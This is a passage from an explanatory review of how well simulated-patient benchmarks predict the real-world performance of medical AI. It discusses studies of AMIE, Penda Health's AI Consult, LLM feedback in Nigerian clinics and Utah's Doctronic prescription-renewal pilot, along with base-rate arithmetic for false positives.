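The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with users, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 users left out important information in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. The larger drop came afterwards, because users often left the relevant condition out of their answers, and below 35% of answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant, so users had to pick out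 the good suggestions themselves.

AgentClinic and SDBench would miss this second loss, because nobody checks whether the patient understood the diagnosis or acted on it.

The simulated users were also much more uniform than people. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated users for each model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. A scenario's score with simulated users only weakly predicted its score with people. Where simulated users chose the right course of action 10 points more often, people did so only 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores.

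Each of these estimates is based on ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide, but all of them exclude a one-to-one relationship. The estimates show that simulated users poorly predict which scenarios people find hard. The study compared only three models, too few to tell whether simulated users could identify the best one.

The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and a person in pain might describe theirs differently. All three models date from 2024, and the simulated users had fairly simple instructions, so a more careful design such as EvoPatient might come closer to human behaviour. A doctor agent also has an advantage over these models, because it is instructed to interview the patient instead of waiting for questions.

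### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it between April and November 2025 with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, and AMIE ended the chat by suggesting possible diagnoses. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

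A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but with a sample that small, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future.

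Three physicians reviewed the records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who attended their appointments. AMIE had listed it first for 56% of them, among its top three for 75%, and in its full list of up to seven for 90%. Other physicians, who did not know which plan was whose, rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about the same as the clinicians'. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

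This comparison is not fully independent, because the clinicians could read AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read them, the clinician thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so AMIE may have influenced some of the answers it was marked against. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these 52 patients, though their illnesses may simply have been more obvious. On the other hand, only the clinicians could examine the patient.

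AMIE is one of the few systems with results from both simulated and real consultations. Brodeur and colleagues report that in earlier studies with patient actors, it matched primary care doctors and did better in some respects. The clinic results are similar for diagnosis but less favourable for treatment plans. The comparison is only rough, because the clinic study used a newer version of AMIE and switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 patients. Because the earlier studies used human actors, the results support testing with actors more than testing with patient agents.

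Real patients also did things that case files seldom include. Two had to leave the study during the chat because the complaint on their chart was not what they wanted to discuss. One wanted to talk about a pregnancy and the other about mental health, both of which the study excluded. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had many drugs to list. The study probably understates such problems, since it required a laptop or desktop computer and accepted only patients whose primary language was English.

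With no comparison group, the study can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier.

### Better notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the record as the clinical officer fills it in. A green signal means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red signal requires the officer to read a warning before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

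*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group and 4.3% in the other said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, or at Penda Health, which runs the clinics.

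Korom and colleagues also had language models review the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors and a 22% reduction in treatment errors, both larger than the reductions in the physicians' ratings. An environment that relies on a judge model could exaggerate an improvement in the same way.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomized trial in which 52 clinical officers had access to AI Consult and 51 worked without it. The officers saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

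| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, which may explain the reversal; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. The adjusted result is compatible with no effect, since its 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

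In a sample of 2,000 visits, notes from visits with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. AI Consult would have looked like a clear success in a simulator that scored only the diagnosis and the plan.

Part of the explanation may be that the officers often didn't follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72%. Most primary care patients also recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. The trial could have missed benefits that take longer to appear, such as better blood pressure control.

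Simulator scores for AI Consult itself are hard to find. GPT-4o's SDBench score is weak evidence of how well the model can warn a clinical officer about a common infection.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese health centres to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. Brodeur and colleagues write that chatbots of this kind make consultations more efficient and make care seem better coordinated, which are real advantages but not improvements in health.

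### Reviewers who had seen the patient

A judge model in a simulator reads a transcript, much as a reviewer reads a doctor's notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a reviewer reaches the same verdict as someone who has met the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated every patient, so neither plan affected anyone's care. The physician later rated both plans without being told which was which.

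After receiving the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The feedback also raised the number of tests they considered unlikely to be useful, from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

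Three academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients without having met them.

| Change in the share of plans with an error, same 59 patients | |
|---|---|
| Academic doctors who read the notes | −15.8 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | −3.6 points (could be due to chance) |

The researchers chose these patients because the physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or seen a large change between the two plans, so the figures don't represent the whole study. They also don't show that the academic doctors were wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up a more intensive treatment. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

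Even so, the result gives reason for caution about trajectory rubrics. An expert can rate a plan more highly even when it is no better for the patient, and a judge that sees only the simulated conversation cannot tell when this has happened.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Zhu and colleagues call a medical agent assisted if a clinician confirms every decision, cooperative if it plans and uses tools while a clinician reviews the results, and fully autonomous if it completes whole workflows and calls on a human only for exceptions. They conclude that no current system has fully reached the last level.

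The closest documented case is a pilot in Utah, which in January 2026 allowed an AI agent from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and physicians review the agent's output for the first 250 patients. The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

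The results published so far describe supervised use. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that a physician reviews every recommendation in the first phase. Over the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals.

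The agent therefore recommended a renewal that the physician did not support in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests (0.72 × 0.09 ≈ 0.065). Some of these disagreements may have been harmless, and the sample was small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Simulator scores for this agent are hard to find, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they would have predicted the 91%.

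### A thousand patients, ten of them ill

Most people who visit a clinic do not have a given serious disease, but many simulated patients are chosen because they do. An agent that looks useful in simulation can therefore be impractical in a clinic. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 clinic patients have a certain disease. The doctor agent detects it in 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly diagnoses it in 10% of those who don't (its false-positive rate).

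| | Agent diagnoses the disease | Agent does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Does not have it | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| **Total** | **107** | **893** | **1,000** |

Only 8 of the 107 patients the agent diagnoses (7.5%) have the disease. The other 99 may need further tests, and some may get treatment they don't need.

A test set in which everyone is ill, like SDBench, would measure only the first agent's 80% detection rate, so it could rank a less useful agent higher. Suppose a second agent detects only 70% of sick patients but has a false-positive rate of 1%. In the clinic, it would find 7 of the 10 sick patients and raise about 10 false alarms. The first agent would find one more sick patient but raise 89 more false alarms, and many clinics would prefer the second. The first agent would still score higher on the test set, and an agent that diagnosed the disease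 in everybody would score highest, at 100%.

Adding healthy patients helps only if the designer also corrects for how common the disease is. With 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, the first agent would make 400 correct diagnoses and raise 50 false alarms, so 89% of its positive diagnoses would be right. The agent is exactly the same as the one that is right 7.5% of the time in the clinic. To predict its performance there, the designer should measure the sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately and apply them to the clinic's own numbers:

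Share of positive diagnoses that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

A simulated hospital needs many healthy cases to measure an agent's false-positive rate well. If an agent wrongly diagnosed disease in 10 of 100 healthy patients, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The forecast for a clinic with 1,000 healthy patients would then range from roughly 40 to 160 false alarms.

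In the Nigerian clinics, prevalence was low even for malaria, a common concern. The health workers planned malaria tests for 54% of the patients in that part of the study, but only 2.6% had symptoms and a positive test. The language model's feedback reduced the share tested to 50%. The physicians ordered the test for 24% and missed hardly any more cases. For urinary infections and anaemia, the feedback increased testing but did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

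### A filter before trials

A simulator that predicts patient outcomes only roughly could still be useful for removing weak systems before anyone tests them on patients. In an invented example, developers have 100 systems, 20 of which would help patients. The simulator passes 90% of the helpful systems and 40% of the others, so 18 helpful systems and 32 others go on to trials. This halves the number of trials and raises the share that succeed from 20% to 36%. Most of the systems that passed would still fail with patients, so the trials remain necessary.

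Some dangers are also easier to study in a simulator. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions among nearly 10,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. A simulator can present the same dangerous drug interaction hundreds of times without hurting anyone. An agent that orders ten times the right dose for a simulated patient has a fault that developers need to fix, even if the patient's conversation was unrealistic.

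Brodeur and colleagues used simulated patients to help refine AMIE's instructions, and they excluded mental health complaints from the clinic study because earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE for them.

The argument against relying on simulators is that they may not separate helpful systems from unhelpful ones. If a simulator passed both kinds at the same rate, the share of successful trials would stay at 20%, and the simulator would also discard some helpful systems. Bean and colleagues' simulated users were easier to help than real people, so a system could pass in simulation and still fail with the public. Simulators can also reject systems for the wrong reasons. In MedEvoEval, for example, formatting errors lowered Qwen3.5's score.

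Developers may also tune a system to suit the simulator. Abaluck and colleagues refined their prompt through pilots and simulated feedback, partly to avoid excessive lab testing. With real patients, the feedback still increased the number of tests that physicians thought unlikely to be useful. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators consider testing with human users before any public deployment in healthcare.

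Utah allowed Doctronic to begin a pilot of AI-driven prescription renewals without first requiring a randomized trial. The approval covered only this narrow task, with physicians checking the first patients and regular reports to the state. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says the office may require changes if it observes risks.

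In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate shutdown of the state's automated renewal pilot, warning that it bypasses critical clinical safeguards, but officials kept it running (Medical Economics, 2026). Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.
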